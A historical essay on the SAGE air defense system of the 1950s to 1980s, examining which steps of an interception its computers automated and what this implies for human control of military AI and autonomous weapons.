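# SAGE and human control of weapons: what automating 1950s air defense does and does not predict about military AI

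## What SAGE was, and the claim made about it

SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) was the computerized air defense system that guarded North America against Soviet bombers from 1958 until the early 1980s. It merged reports from many radars into one picture of the sky, displayed it to Air Force crews at consoles, and helped them send fighters and missiles against intruders. The usual short account describes two stages. At first, operators picked targets on their screens with light guns, handheld sensors used to select a symbol, and ordered an attack. Later, SAGE sent its tracking data straight to the autopilots of missiles and some interceptor aircraft, which then held their course to the target "without operator intervention".

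Told that way, SAGE looks like an early case of people losing control of weapons to a machine, and it seems to support a common prediction about military AI. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) predicts that if AI helps soldiers, pressure to use more of it will follow, and that continued success will gradually reduce people to supervisors and finally to a "killswitch operator" who watches a weapon that is always on. Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that much of this has already happened in air defense. They catalogued 28 air defense systems, examined cases from 1988 to 2020 in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft, and concluded that piecemeal delegation had moved operators "from active control to passive supervision". If the popular story about SAGE is right, that shift began thirty years before the earliest of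 these cases.

Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, uses the same story for the opposite purpose, as grounds for confidence. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes in much the same words how operators ordered the defenses to engage, and how SAGE could later update the "shooters" directly "without intermediate human intervention". Work counts this among eight decades of effective and safe automation in American weapons.

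Accounts also differ on how much work SAGE left to people. The technology website Gizmodo wrote that SAGE's "sole purpose" was to analyze radar data and relay targeting information to fighters' autopilots, which would leave the crews nothing to do. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar 2019), a Harvard dissertation on air defense and nuclear command, describes computers that "assisted human operators". Volmar's description is much more accurate, because each SAGE site had more than a hundred operator stations, which a system that only sent data to autopilots would have had little use for.

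### From the Soviet bomb to the direction center

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. A few days later, an American weather plane picked up radioactive dust east of Kamchatka, and President Truman announced the test on September 23. Americans soon learned that Soviet bombers could reach them over the Arctic. The Air Force's response led to the creation of Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research center that designed SAGE. In its own history, the laboratory recalls "a sense of fear and helplessness" in the country.

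Air forces already had a method for stopping bombers, called ground-controlled interception. A fighter pilot has little chance of finding a distant bomber alone, so controllers on the ground track both aircraft, work out where their paths can meet, and radio the pilot a heading. Britain fought the Battle of Britain with a national system of this kind. It was slow because every radar report passed through telephone operators and people who plotted it on a map, and the positions on the map could be five minutes old. In that time a propeller bomber flying at 225 miles per hour moves about 19 miles, while a jet bomber flying at 600 miles per hour moves 50.

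Low-flying bombers made the problem worse, because radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon. In 1950, a committee under the MIT physicist George Valley calculated that a bomber would need to fly low for only about a tenth of its journey to slip between the existing stations. The remedy was a dense network of radars, but it would produce more reports than people with telephones could combine in time. *The SAGE Story*, from MITRE, the nonprofit company that took over the system's engineering, gives the same two gaps, in high-speed interception and low-altitude radar cover, as the reason for SAGE.

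In August 1950 the Air Force wrote that manual methods of warning and control would cause "intolerable" delays. People still make that argument. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports the view of Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, that command and control for the planned American missile shield must make decisions without human input. But much of the delay that worried planners in 1950 came from collecting and plotting reports, while Porter's argument extends to the decisions themselves.

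SAGE operated from direction centers, four-story buildings in which one computer and over a hundred Air Force personnel ran the air defense of a sector. Radars sent their reports to the center by telephone line. The computer, IBM's AN/FSQ-7, weighed 250 tons and used 49,000 vacuum tubes. It was a pair of machines, so that one could take over from the other. The first center began work at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey in the summer of 1958. By Lincoln Laboratory's count, SAGE had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers that supervised them when it was fully deployed in 1963. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* counts 23 linked sites in the United States and Canada, some of which stayed in service until 1982. Estimates of the cost range from 8 to 12 billion dollars, well above the cost of the Manhattan Project. By the time SAGE was complete, the main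 Soviet threat had shifted from bombers to missiles.

No Soviet raid ever came, so everything known about SAGE's performance comes from trials and exercises. In tests of a prototype around Boston in the winter of 1955 to 1956, 24 of 62 interceptors reached their targets. By 1957 the prototype's success rate was almost 100 percent, provided that the raid did not exceed the number of interceptions it could direct at once. Large exercises in the early 1960s suggested that the defense would have stopped only about a quarter of the bombers. None of these results show how readily a crew under real attack would have questioned what the computer showed, which matters more to an argument about control than how well the system caught aircraft.

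### One bomber, one interceptor

The engagement loop is the sequence of tasks in an attack on an aircraft, from detecting the aircraft to attacking it and checking the result. A person or a machine can do each task. Work gives the military names for much the same sequence, "detect-to-engage" or "kill chain". Suppose one bomber is flying south over Maine toward Boston, and one interceptor stands ready at Otis Air Force Base on Cape Cod.

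1. **Detect.** A radar receives an echo from the bomber.
2. **Track.** Successive echoes join into a line with a speed and a direction, so that a scatter of dots becomes one moving aircraft.
3. **Identify.** The track gets a label: hostile, friendly, or perhaps an airliner that has strayed from its flight plan.
4. **Assign a weapon.** Several fighters and missiles may be within reach. The interceptor at Otis gets the job.
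5. **Commit.** An order sends this interceptor against this bomber.
6. **Guide.** The interceptor flies the headings, speeds and altitudes that bring it within range.
7. **Fire.** The interceptor launches its weapons.
8. **Assess.** The direction center learns whether the bomber is down. If it is still flying, the sequence returns to the assignment of a weapon, which is why "loop" fits better than "chain".

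Identifying, assigning and committing together determine which aircraft is attacked and with what weapon. Guidance carries out that choice, so it can be fully automated without changing who makes the choice. Similarly, a taxi passenger picks the destination whether or not the driver uses satellite navigation.

The separation is not perfect. If two tracks cross and the computer confuses them, it will bring the interceptor to the wrong aircraft even if it steers faultlessly, in effect changing the target unless a controller or the pilot notices. The designers had reason to care about such cases because the mock raids in Lincoln Laboratory's trials of early 1956 included bombers that flew less than 1,000 feet apart and crossed, split or joined their tracks.

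### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases dominate the debate about who controls a weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it selects a target and attacks with no human input. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined the terms this way for robots and warned that a human on the loop is effectively out of it when supervision is very limited.

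The Pentagon's terms differ slightly. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched the on-the-loop weapon to what a Pentagon directive of November 2012 calls a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", and the out-of-the-loop weapon to its "autonomous weapon system". But the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both, so a weapon can be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense even while a person is watching it and able to switch it off.

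The three phrases do not give a single answer for SAGE. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping the phrases altogether, says that a person's place depends on where one draws the loop. One example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, but merely watches, and so is on the loop, if it covers only the control of speed and distance. The interceptor from Otis can also be described in two ways. The pilot is supervising an autopilot if the loop covers only guidance, but if it covers the whole engagement, it includes whoever committed the interceptor, and nothing flies until that person gives the order. Both descriptions are accurate, and a writer can pick whichever suits the argument, so it is safer to ask about one step at a time.

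DiNapoli also objects that the phrases set no standard for what the person does. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop, and so is a watchkeeper numb with boredom. SAGE operators got bored too. According to the Computer History Museum, operators had penciled remarks such as "Don't you feel useless" on the backs of console knobs.

The missing standard is usually called "meaningful human control". Governments have not agreed on a definition, and campaigners, lawyers and officials have proposed rival ones. A workable definition requires that the people in control understand the situation, have the time and the means to intervene, and bear responsibility for the result. These requirements closely follow the philosopher Peter Asaro's conditions for a legitimate decision to kill, as DiNapoli reports them. The second requirement is the most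 contested. DiNapoli thinks that requiring an ability to intervene in every case is too narrow and does not fit what states already do, whereas Bode and Watts want operators to be able both to abort an attack and to scrutinize how the machine selected its target.

For the officer who commits the interceptor from Otis, understanding would mean knowing that the track might be an airliner off course and that the computer might have confused it with another track. The officer has little time, since a jet bomber 200 miles from Boston is about 20 minutes away, but the means to act would include a radio call that turns the interceptor back. Responsibility rests with the named officer who gave the order. Automatic steering affects some of this, since a pilot who no longer flies by hand may notice more or less, but it does not by itself remove any of the three parts.

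### Choosing a target and steering toward it

The light gun and the autopilot were used for different steps of an interception, though the popular claim presents them as a before and an after, which suggests that the autopilot replaced the light gun. An operator used the light gun to point out an aircraft to the computer, either to choose it as a target or, as the Computer History Museum notes, just to give it an identification number. The autopilot was part of guidance, where the direct radio link took over from a controller who read headings to the pilot. The phrase "without operator intervention" describes how an interceptor kept to its course after someone had sent it. A crew could use both the light gun and the autopilot in the same interception.

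The word "later" is also misleading. In a 1953 memorandum, Valley and the computer designer Jay Forrester already listed guiding weapons among the computer's functions. Before the first direction center opened, Lincoln Laboratory tested the idea on its prototype with a B-26 whose autopilot took steering commands from the computer. Automatic steering was therefore part of the design from early on, which counts against reading SAGE as a case where the Air Force kept delegating more because earlier delegation had succeeded. The equipment did, however, reach the squadrons after the consoles were in use.

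Self-steering weapons were not new either. Work's history of them starts with the Mk-24 "Fido", an American torpedo of 1943 that homed on the noise of German submarines. American policy still classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it steers itself to a target a person has selected, and as autonomous if it selects the target itself.

This does not prove that people in SAGE kept the choice of target in any strong sense. A computer that draws the tracks and works out which defenses can reach them shapes what an operator sees before anyone gives an order. People could have lost much of the decision at the console, even without the autopilot. That leaves open what automation in SAGE removed from people at each of the eight steps, and whether the pattern applies to other weapons, including those with no pilot aboard and those in which software also identifies the target or fires.

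## 1950 to 1959: what SAGE's operators decided and what the computer did

Before SAGE, people did almost every task in the engagement loop. Near the end of the Second World War, the United States had more than 70 radar stations for ground-controlled interception. It let them decay after Japan surrendered, then revived many in the late 1940s as the Manual System. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs 1986), a memoir by one of SAGE's design engineers, describes how the stations worked. Operators watched scopes on which each aircraft appeared as a blip, and telephoned its position to neighboring stations. Others stood on scaffolding behind a large plexiglass board and marked the aircraft on it in grease pencil. Officers facing the board directed the fighters.

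A controller could allow for the age of those marks by extending the bomber's line on the board, but this worked only while the bomber flew straight. If a jet flying at 600 miles per hour turned 30 degrees just after someone marked its position, five minutes later it would be about 26 miles from where the extended line put it, compared with about 10 miles for a propeller bomber flying at 225. The interceptor's mark was also late.

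Checking reports took further time. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture by two SAGE veterans and a historian, describes the Ground Observer Corps. At its peak, 305,000 volunteers watched the sky with binoculars and telephoned the nearest air base when they saw something. The base then had to decide whether the sighting was worth acting on, and by that time a real bomber would have arrived. Edwards, the historian, said commanders ignored the reports.

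SAGE's software ran in 15-second cycles, designed around the sweep of a radar. A jet at 600 miles per hour covers 2.5 miles in that time. *Sage*, a 1957 account by the designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington, gives a response time of several seconds for guiding weapons and for showing operators the information they requested. In other functions, new data could take several minutes to take effect throughout the system.

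### How the Air Force came to choose a computer

George Valley's committee, set up by the Air Force in December 1949, called the existing system "lame, purblind and idiot-like" and recommended extensive automation, with computers to handle bookkeeping, surveillance and control. In a 1947 requirement, the Air Force had already asked for a system that would work without people. The committee's list was more modest because it covered tasks the Manual System did slowly and did not mention deciding what to attack, although "control" could include some of that.

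MIT had a suitable computer that needed a sponsor. Whirlwind had begun as the controller for a Navy flight simulator, and it had become so expensive that the Navy's research office was about to cut its budget to roughly a tenth. In the lecture with Earnest and colleagues, Edwards said that by the time Valley came looking for a computer, the project's leader, Jay Forrester, had already written long reports on how computers could direct naval and antisubmarine warfare.

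The Air Force also had a design that would have left tracking to people. Engineers at the University of Michigan proposed that operators at the radar sites follow each aircraft by hand, using a ball to keep a cursor on its blip, while an analog computer predicted where the blip would appear next. They argued that the human eye is better than a machine at telling an aircraft from noise. Their argument had merit. Earnest, who worked on connecting weapons to SAGE, said that SAGE could not track bombers that jammed its radars or dropped chaff, the metal strips that clutter a radar screen.

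In May 1953 the Air Force's research command chose MIT's system over Michigan's, although the Air Defense Command, which would have to operate the winning system, preferred Michigan's. Jacobs gives several reasons for the choice. MIT's design combined the data from overlapping radars in one place, so stations did not have to hand aircraft over to one another by telephone. MIT's Whirlwind computer was also receiving radar data over a commercial telephone line by September 1950 and directed its first live interception in April 1951, while Michigan's system existed only on paper. Finally, MIT's president, James Killian, offered to withdraw if the Air Force had already settled on Michigan, which turned the choice into a contest of prestige between the two universities.

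The next, larger trial used the Cape Cod System, which linked Whirlwind to a long-range radar at the tip of Cape Cod and to shorter-range radars around New England. The system was fully operational by September 1953, and American strategic bombers played the attackers. Crews flew about 5,000 sorties against it and the experimental sector that grew out of it. According to IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a manual for the SAGE computer, the first phase of testing was meant to find obvious problems and the second to measure capacity and accuracy. These tests mostly concerned the machine. They could show how many aircraft the system could follow, but not how often an operator would catch a wrong identification.

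*BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a technical study of SAGE's later backup system, states that the Air Force decided to build the full system because the Cape Cod results were so impressive. The dates only partly support this. The research command chose MIT's design based on smaller demonstrations, four months before the Cape Cod System was fully operational. But the first production contract for the computer, in February 1954, came after the trials had begun.

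Volmar doubts that SAGE was a straightforward answer to a military problem. The dissertation's title refers to the "garbage-can model" from organizational sociology, which holds that problems and solutions in large organizations can arise separately and then join up unpredictably. Whirlwind fits this model well because it was a solution before anyone had connected it to air defense. The model explains less about why the Air Force wanted a new system, since the Manual System's delays were real, but it helps explain why the Air Force ended up with SAGE against the wishes of the command that would use it.

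Edwards adds that many senior Air Force officers resisted SAGE because they planned to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground and did not expect to need much air defense. Civilian engineers gradually persuaded them of what computers could do. By the end the Air Force had become the military's leading advocate of computers, and about 25 other computerized command systems were under construction. This growth does resemble the prediction that automation leads to more automation. But the contest with Michigan, which the computer won, was about whether people or a computer should follow the blips. Nobody had chosen the computer because it judged targets better than officers did.

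### One interception, console by console

The direction center at Stewart Air Force Base in New York, whose sector ran from Maine to Connecticut, would have handled the bomber flying south over Maine toward Boston. Its crew worked on the top floor, in separate rooms for surveillance, identification, weapons and command. According to Everett and colleagues, one room could need up to 50 operators. A typical console had a 19-inch screen with a map of the sector and symbols for the aircraft, a smaller screen for text such as the weather at air bases, and keys for sending instructions to the computer. Many also had a light gun.

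Operators helped decide which radar echoes reached the computer. Radars pick up hills and buildings as well as aircraft, and these unwanted echoes would have overwhelmed the telephone lines and the computer. For the short-range radars, according to IBM, an operator removed them at a special console. Each echo appeared on the screen as a blue flash followed by a long yellow glow, and a light sensor above the screen reported only the blue flashes to the computer. The operator painted over the unwanted echoes with a liquid that blocked blue light, so the computer no longer received them but the operator could still see the yellow glow. If a bomber crossed a painted patch, the computer would not have received that radar's echoes of it either.

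Next, an operator in the air surveillance room started a track by pointing out the bomber's blip to the computer with a light gun, which contained a photocell and a trigger. The operator held the gun over the blip and pulled the trigger, and the gun sent a signal when that spot on the screen lit up. Because the screen drew its contents piece by piece, the computer could determine from the signal's timing which piece the operator had selected. It could then attach a track number, an altitude or an identification to the right aircraft. Jacobs says that linking information to a position in this way was one of the light gun's first uses, in the Cape Cod System.

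From then on the computer tracked the bomber, calculating its position and speed from new radar reports, while operators monitored the traffic and passed unidentified tracks to the next room. Automatic tracking still depended on people acting at the right moment. In a 1964 test of crews and equipment at Luke Air Force Base, badly timed human and technical operations often cut tracks short.

SAGE used three kinds of evidence to identify aircraft. Some aircraft carried a transponder, a radio that answers a radar signal with a code, and needed no further attention. Others approached the coast along set corridors and gave agreed passwords or made agreed maneuvers. Finally, every military and commercial flight had to file a flight plan. The computer continually compared the plans with the radar tracks, counted how often an aircraft strayed from its course, and alerted the crew each time.

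The computer was therefore good at identifying harmless aircraft. Any aircraft it could not identify as harmless went to the operators in the identification room, who decided whether to call it hostile. But their decisions depended on how the computer had sorted the aircraft. If an airliner had no working transponder and someone had entered its flight plan wrongly, it would reach the operators among the suspicious tracks. If the computer matched a bomber to the wrong flight plan, the operators might not look at it closely.

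Once the operators had called the track hostile, an alarm sounded in the weapons room. *In Your Defense*, an Air Force film of the period that Earnest and colleagues played at their lecture, shows what happened next. Two officers, the Senior Director and the Senior Weapons Director, assessed the threat on their screens. The track then went to a Weapons Director, who decided to send interceptors and gave control of the interception to an Intercept Director. The Intercept Director's screen showed that the fighters had taken off and that their target was track A-137. A few characters beside the interceptor's symbol identified it as an interceptor and showed that the tracking was good and which two officers were in charge of it. A line showed its heading.

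The commitment thus passed through at least two people, though Earnest's account of the order differs slightly from the film's. When an audience member asked whether SAGE could launch a weapon without human intervention, Earnest answered that it "always required two levels": a Weapons Director designated the target and handed it to an Intercept Director, who then launched the missile or the aircraft. In the film, the fighters appear to be on their way when the Intercept Director takes over. The practice may have varied, or the film may have compressed it. In both versions, one officer chose the target before a second officer handled the interception. Officers could use a light gun to show the computer which track they had chosen.

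The computer, supervised by the Intercept Director, calculated the heading, speed and altitude needed to guide the fighter to the bomber. A controller relayed these instructions by voice, or a radio data link sent them to the aircraft. Earnest recalled that the early guidance program did not account for how wide a circle an interceptor needs to turn, which matters when a fighter has to swing around and approach a bomber from the side. A later version corrected this.

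SAGE's part in the attack ended before the shot. Its task was to bring the fighter close enough to finish the interception by itself. In the film, the fighters lock their radars onto the bombers and fire rockets, with no further order from the direction center. For an interceptor with a pilot, then, the order to attack was the commitment itself, and the last person able to notice a mistake was in the cockpit. (The pilotless Bomarc missile had a fire button in the direction center instead.)

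The film covers the assessment of results in one sentence: "The battle is over, the enemy destroyed." A real battle would have been messier. Everett and colleagues stressed that the crew needed to know how earlier weapons had fared before committing new ones. The computer helped by keeping count of the weapons already committed. It also guided the surviving fighters home.

### Advice from the computer

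The computer did the arithmetic for choosing a weapon. Its Automatic Target and Battery Evaluation routine matched weapons to targets by calculating where each available weapon could meet the intruder. In the manual command posts, people had done this with a circular calculator nicknamed the "Whiz Wheel". The Army used the same routine in its own control system for Nike antiaircraft missiles.

The underlying geometry is simple. Let the bomber be at position *B* with velocity *v*, and let the interceptor's base be at *W*. If the interceptor takes off after a delay *d* and flies at speed *s*, the two can meet at the time *t* that satisfies

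|*B* + *vt* − *W*| = *s*(*t* − *d*).

The left side is the bomber's distance from the base at time *t*, and the right side is how far the interceptor has flown. If a bomber is 200 miles away and flying straight at the base at 600 miles per hour, and an interceptor of the same speed needs five minutes to get airborne, they meet after 12.5 minutes, 75 miles from the base. A computer can repeat this calculation for every base and every weapon within reach, and show which of them could stop the bomber and how far from the base.

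By the same calculation, each additional minute before takeoff brings the meeting point five miles closer to the base. An officer who spent two minutes making sure that the track was not an airliner would give up ten miles. That loss matters, and it grows in a mass raid, when the same officer has many tracks to consider. But the delay was tolerable for a single bomber at this distance, which helps explain how SAGE could automate plotting and guidance without automating the decision.

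The evidence indicates that the routine for interceptors only advised operators. Everett and colleagues list predicted interception points among the information the computer could display to help an operator decide. IBM likewise says the computer showed the crew possible courses of action. In the film, the Weapons Director makes the choice. Earnest's two levels apply to missiles launched from SAGE as well as to aircraft. The evidence is less clear for the Army's Nike batteries. Earnest said only that new software let SAGE hand targets over to them, which could mean that either an officer or a computer passed on the target.

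The computer's advice could still steer a Weapons Director's decision, because the director saw a picture that the computer had already filtered. It had joined the blips into tracks, removed much of the clutter and calculated the options. The computer could also force an urgent display onto an operator's screen, and it could reject an operator's instruction, showing the reason on the smaller screen. Many rejections were probably clerical, such as when a request made no sense for the chosen track, but an officer in a hurry had limited means of contesting them.

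The crew had some ways to check this picture. Operators could ask for additional information, and some displays showed the radar data behind the tracks. They could also question a radar site or another center by telephone or radio. But they may not have made such checks often during a raid, because with a hundred tracks on the screen, checking one against the radar data would have meant neglecting the rest.

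### Why people kept identification and commitment

Everett and his fellow designers wrote that many tasks were still "better performed by the man". Operators could pass the computer's results on by telephone or radio, and could recognize certain patterns more quickly and meaningfully than "any of our present computers". Most important, the system needed them for tactical judgments, such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons.

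This is strong evidence that SAGE's designers meant people to choose the targets. But the reasons they gave are weaker than they first appear, because they concern only who does a task better. The designers don't argue here that an officer should make the decision because someone has to answer for it, or because a machine should not order an attack. The word "present" also leaves open the possibility that a future computer could recognize patterns as well as an operator.

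J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who had worked on air defense at Lincoln Laboratory, took a less flattering view in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He wrote that in some large control systems the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. He called these "semi-automatic" systems, which "started out to be fully automatic but fell short of the goal". The passage does not mention SAGE, but SAGE was the best-known system with "semi-automatic" in its name, and Licklider knew it well.

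Some evidence supports this reading. The 1947 requirement had asked for a defense that worked without people. According to IBM, the authorities saw a need for a "rapid, accurate, automatic system". Until July 1954 SAGE was called the Lincoln Transition System, because it was meant as a step toward an "ultimate" system that the laboratory was also supposed to work on. When Earnest told the audience that a launch always required people, Edwards added that the designers had considered making launches automatic.

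But Licklider's description fits the hopes of some of SAGE's sponsors better than it fits the system MIT built. The Valley Committee had recommended computers for specific kinds of work. The Cape Cod System had about 30 operating positions, and the direction centers that followed had over a hundred people each, with displays, keys and light guns designed for their jobs. The engineers seem to have planned a division of labor from early on, rather than using operators as a stopgap for a machine that did not work, even if some hoped to shift that division later.

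The two accounts agree that in the 1950s people identified the hostile aircraft and committed the weapons, but they disagree about whether this was the plan or fell short of it. In both accounts, people kept these tasks because machines could not yet do them as well, so neither gives a reason for people to keep them if computers improved enough.

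## 1951 to 1983: steering commands sent straight to the interceptor's autopilot

After an officer committed a fighter, the pilot received the computer's headings, speeds and altitudes either by voice from a controller on the radio or as coded signals over a data link, which the instruments displayed. If the aircraft had a suitable autopilot, the pilot could also connect it to the link, and the aircraft would then turn and level off on command. The link and the autopilot were separate changes, since the link replaced the controller's spoken headings even when the pilot still flew by hand.

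### A data link before the first direction center

Work on the link began at about the same time as the plan for SAGE. McMullen's *History of Air Defense Weapons 1946–1962*, an official history written for the Air Defense Command, dates the start of development to 1951. That August, scientists at MIT finished Project Charles, a study of air defense that endorsed a central digital computer. Air Defense Command's *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958* calls automation, which industry was only beginning to use, the "key thought" of the scientists' conclusions.

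The experimental SAGE sector at Lexington, Massachusetts, completed in 1955, already had a data link. According to IBM, the link was for experiments with specially equipped aircraft, and the finished system provided for both data links and voice channels. The designers had therefore planned for both before the first direction center opened.

The equipment reached the squadrons late because of ordinary problems with fit and supply. In June 1954 the Air Force authorized the purchase of an early receiver for its F-86D interceptors, then learned that the set needed 1,000 cubic inches (a ten-inch cube) more room than the aircraft had to spare. Engineers solved that problem but then had to wait for the coupler, which passed signals from the ground to the aircraft's equipment. General Electric expected to have it in March 1955 but did not deliver it in quantity until May 1956. The F-86Ds began to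 get their data links that summer, two years before the direction center at McGuire began operating, and the refitted aircraft were renamed the F-86L.

Equipping the next interceptor, the F-102A, was harder. The Air Force was in such a hurry that it accepted the first aircraft in January 1956, before anyone had flight-tested the electronics. Hughes Aircraft, which made them, had delivered 384 fire-control systems by the end of that year, all without the automatic attack feature or a data link. The link that eventually arrived could give wrong information if the frequency changed in extreme cold. The Air Defense Command refused it, relented by December 1957, and received the first F-102A with a factory-fitted link in February 1958. These dates reflect a supply problem rather than a change of policy.

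The plans for the F-108, a long-range interceptor that never flew, are better evidence of growing ambition. Its control system was supposed to operate the aircraft from just after takeoff to just before landing. It was also supposed to assess damage, reject decoys and detect which bombers carried nuclear weapons, tasks that go well beyond steering. The Air Defense Command objected to these tasks in August 1958 because, according to McMullen, it feared delay. The command later decided that any improvement was worth having. Nobody in McMullen's account argues that a person ought to do this work. The Air Force canceled the F-108 in September 1959 because of its cost.

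The early links used frequency division, in which the ground station kept contact with interceptors over 25 radio frequencies. A later version used time division, in which the station sent messages to each aircraft in turn over a single channel. Each message carried an address. An F-106 pilot set one of 32 addresses in the cockpit, and the receiver ignored any message meant for another aircraft.

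The Air Force hoped to have the time-division link ready before the end of 1960. The first sector to use it, Sault Ste. Marie, began in April 1961, and the last sector did not have all its equipment until the autumn of 1962. Lack of money caused part of the delay. At one point the budget covered receivers for the older F-102A but not for 134 F-106s, though the Air Defense Command thought the F-106s should come first.

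### The triangle behind each heading

Suppose a bomber is flying at 500 knots, and an interceptor that can fly at 800 knots is 50 nautical miles off to its side. If the interceptor points straight at the bomber, the bomber keeps moving out of the way, and the interceptor ends up curving in behind it. To meet the bomber by the shortest route, the interceptor has to aim ahead of it by a lead angle, which satisfies

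sin(lead angle) = (target speed / interceptor speed) × sin(angle between the target's heading and the line from target to interceptor).

The bomber is crossing at 90 degrees, whose sine is 1, so the sine of the lead angle is 500/800, or 0.625. The lead angle is about 39 degrees. The two aircraft meet after 4.8 minutes, when the bomber has flown 40 nautical miles and the interceptor 64. This calculation is textbook geometry, not SAGE's program. A real guidance program also has to handle turns, climbs and wind.

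If the controller works from a bomber position that is one minute old and does not correct for the delay, the interceptor arrives 8.3 nautical miles behind the bomber. With a ten-second delay, the miss is 1.4 miles, close enough that the interceptor's own radar has a good chance of finding the bomber. In the F-106, a striped warning appeared on the instrument panel when the target information was more than a minute old.

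When the bomber turns, the interceptor needs a new heading. If the bomber in this example turns 30 degrees away at the start, the lead angle falls to 33 degrees, and the interceptor meets it after 7.1 minutes. The interceptor only has to turn six degrees, but its pilot needs the correction soon, and the bomber may turn again. One controller can easily read such corrections to one pilot, but when several pilots share a frequency, each has to wait while the controller talks to the others.

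### "Follow dolly"

*Serving on a SAGE Combat Crew* (Odle, 2021) describes the controller's work. Odle controlled interceptors from the SAGE center at Duluth, Minnesota, which defended the cities around the Great Lakes. The center's pilots flew training missions every day, usually with one aircraft acting as the bomber.

A pilot entering the practice area checked in by voice. Odle replied "follow dolly", an instruction to connect the aircraft's flight controls to the data link. To begin an interception, Odle gave a technician at the same console the interceptor's call sign, the kind of attack, the altitude and the speed, and the technician pressed the matching buttons. Odle then aimed a light gun at the target on the screen and squeezed the trigger to make the computer pair the interceptor with that target and start sending steering commands.

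The interception thus used both the light gun and the autopilot. Odle also told the pilot by radio that it had begun, which attack to fly, and what heading to take afterward.

While the interceptor followed the steering commands, the pilot searched for the target on the aircraft's own radar and reported its direction and distance. Once sure they had enough information to finish without the link, the pilot said "Judy", took over the interception and became responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart. If Odle had not heard "Judy" by the time the aircraft were six miles apart, Odle told the pilot to break away and attack again from behind. Steering from the ground therefore had to end by a fixed point, even if the pilot was not ready to take over.

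Odle gives three reasons for using the link. It kept Soviet crews from listening in, left them less voice traffic to jam, and let one controller handle more aircraft. All three concern communication, and none implies that a computer steered better than a pilot. Odle also writes of "flying the airplanes" from the console, which suggests that much of the control the pilot gave up went to another person, who worked through a computer.

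### Close control and modified close control

How much control the pilot gave up depended on the mode. *Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE*, a page on a website about the F-106, describes two modes. Under close control, the computer on the ground worked out the interception and sent the aircraft a heading, an altitude and a speed. Under modified close control, it also sent information about the target, and a computer aboard the F-106 worked out the approach. The pilot had a switch that affected the choice of tactics, but it had no effect under close control. The direction center chose the mode.

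James Latta, an F-106 pilot, recalled a flight on which this mattered in an email that Perry posted as *B58 Hustler Intercept* (2015). In 1966 Latta was flying a night interception near Minot, North Dakota, as part of an inspection, and SAGE was guiding him to a position behind his target. He pressed a button that briefly showed the target's speed on his instruments, saw about 0.97 times the speed of sound, and realized that the target was a B-58, a bomber that could reach twice the speed of sound. He had heard that B-58 crews liked to wait until an interceptor had settled in behind them and then accelerate.

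The lead-angle formula shows why this would work. For an interceptor directly behind its target, the angle is 180 degrees, the sine is zero, and the interceptor gains only the difference between the two speeds. If both aircraft fly at Mach 2, it gains nothing. Latta therefore asked the controller twice for an attack from the front quarter, but got no answer. He did not want to explain over the radio, because the B-58's crew might hear him and accelerate, and he could not explain over the data link, because it only carried commands up to the aircraft. So he lit his afterburner, chose his own moment to turn, and was already gaining on the bomber when the controller told him it was speeding up. He reached a simulated firing position as both aircraft neared Mach 2.

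Latta complained about close control in general. In this mode the ground computer offered only three kinds of attack, and it was slow, so the target rarely appeared in the center of the circle marking its predicted position on his radar. The F-106's own computer solved the intercept problem about nine times a second. When the link failed on low-altitude flights, the onboard computer took over with stored information and the circle jumped to the correct position. His squadron still always flew under close control, and he never learned why.

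A former technician named Lorin, replying to Latta's story, defended control from the ground. He argued that the Air Force faced more bombers than it had interceptors, so someone had to make sure that each bomber had an interceptor assigned to it. That is a good reason for the ground to choose the targets but a weaker one for it to choose the angle of attack, since modified close control let the direction center assign targets and leave the angle to the aircraft. Latta's flight is the clearest case in SAGE of automated guidance taking a decision away from someone who understood the situation better. He could still overrule the guidance because he controlled the throttle and had enough experience to know that he should.

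### Who flew the F-106, and who fired

Later writers have described the F-106 as almost a drone. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that SAGE allowed it to fly automatically from liftoff until just before touchdown. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Convair F-106A Delta Dart* describes how the MA-1, the aircraft's electronic control system, could fly the attack, fire the missiles and bring the aircraft home. These accounts have a credible basis in the system's design, since McMullen says that Hughes designed the MA-1 to control the aircraft for nearly the whole flight and that the pilot's main function was to monitor it.

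The people who used and repaired the system describe a busier pilot. In an F-106 with its autopilot connected to the data link, the work was divided as follows:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Officers in the direction center |
| Calculating heading, speed and altitude | The ground computer, or the aircraft's own under modified close control |
| Turning, climbing and leveling off | The autopilot, if the pilot supplied the thrust |
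| Setting the throttle | The pilot |
| Finding the target on radar and locking on | The pilot |
| Selecting and arming the weapon | The pilot |
| Pulling the trigger | The pilot |
| Timing the launch | The aircraft's computer, in most modes |

Several people confirm that the pilot controlled the throttle. Latta wrote that commands from the ground could specify any altitude and speed, but nothing happened until he moved the throttle. *Manufacture Production Model 8-24*, another page on the F-106 website, says that the MA-1 "NEVER regulated the throttle at any time" and that the pilot had to take off, climb, descend and land every time. The accounts in which the autopilot changed altitude seem to contradict this, but they probably differ only in wording. An autopilot can raise the nose, but the aircraft will not climb for long unless someone adds power.

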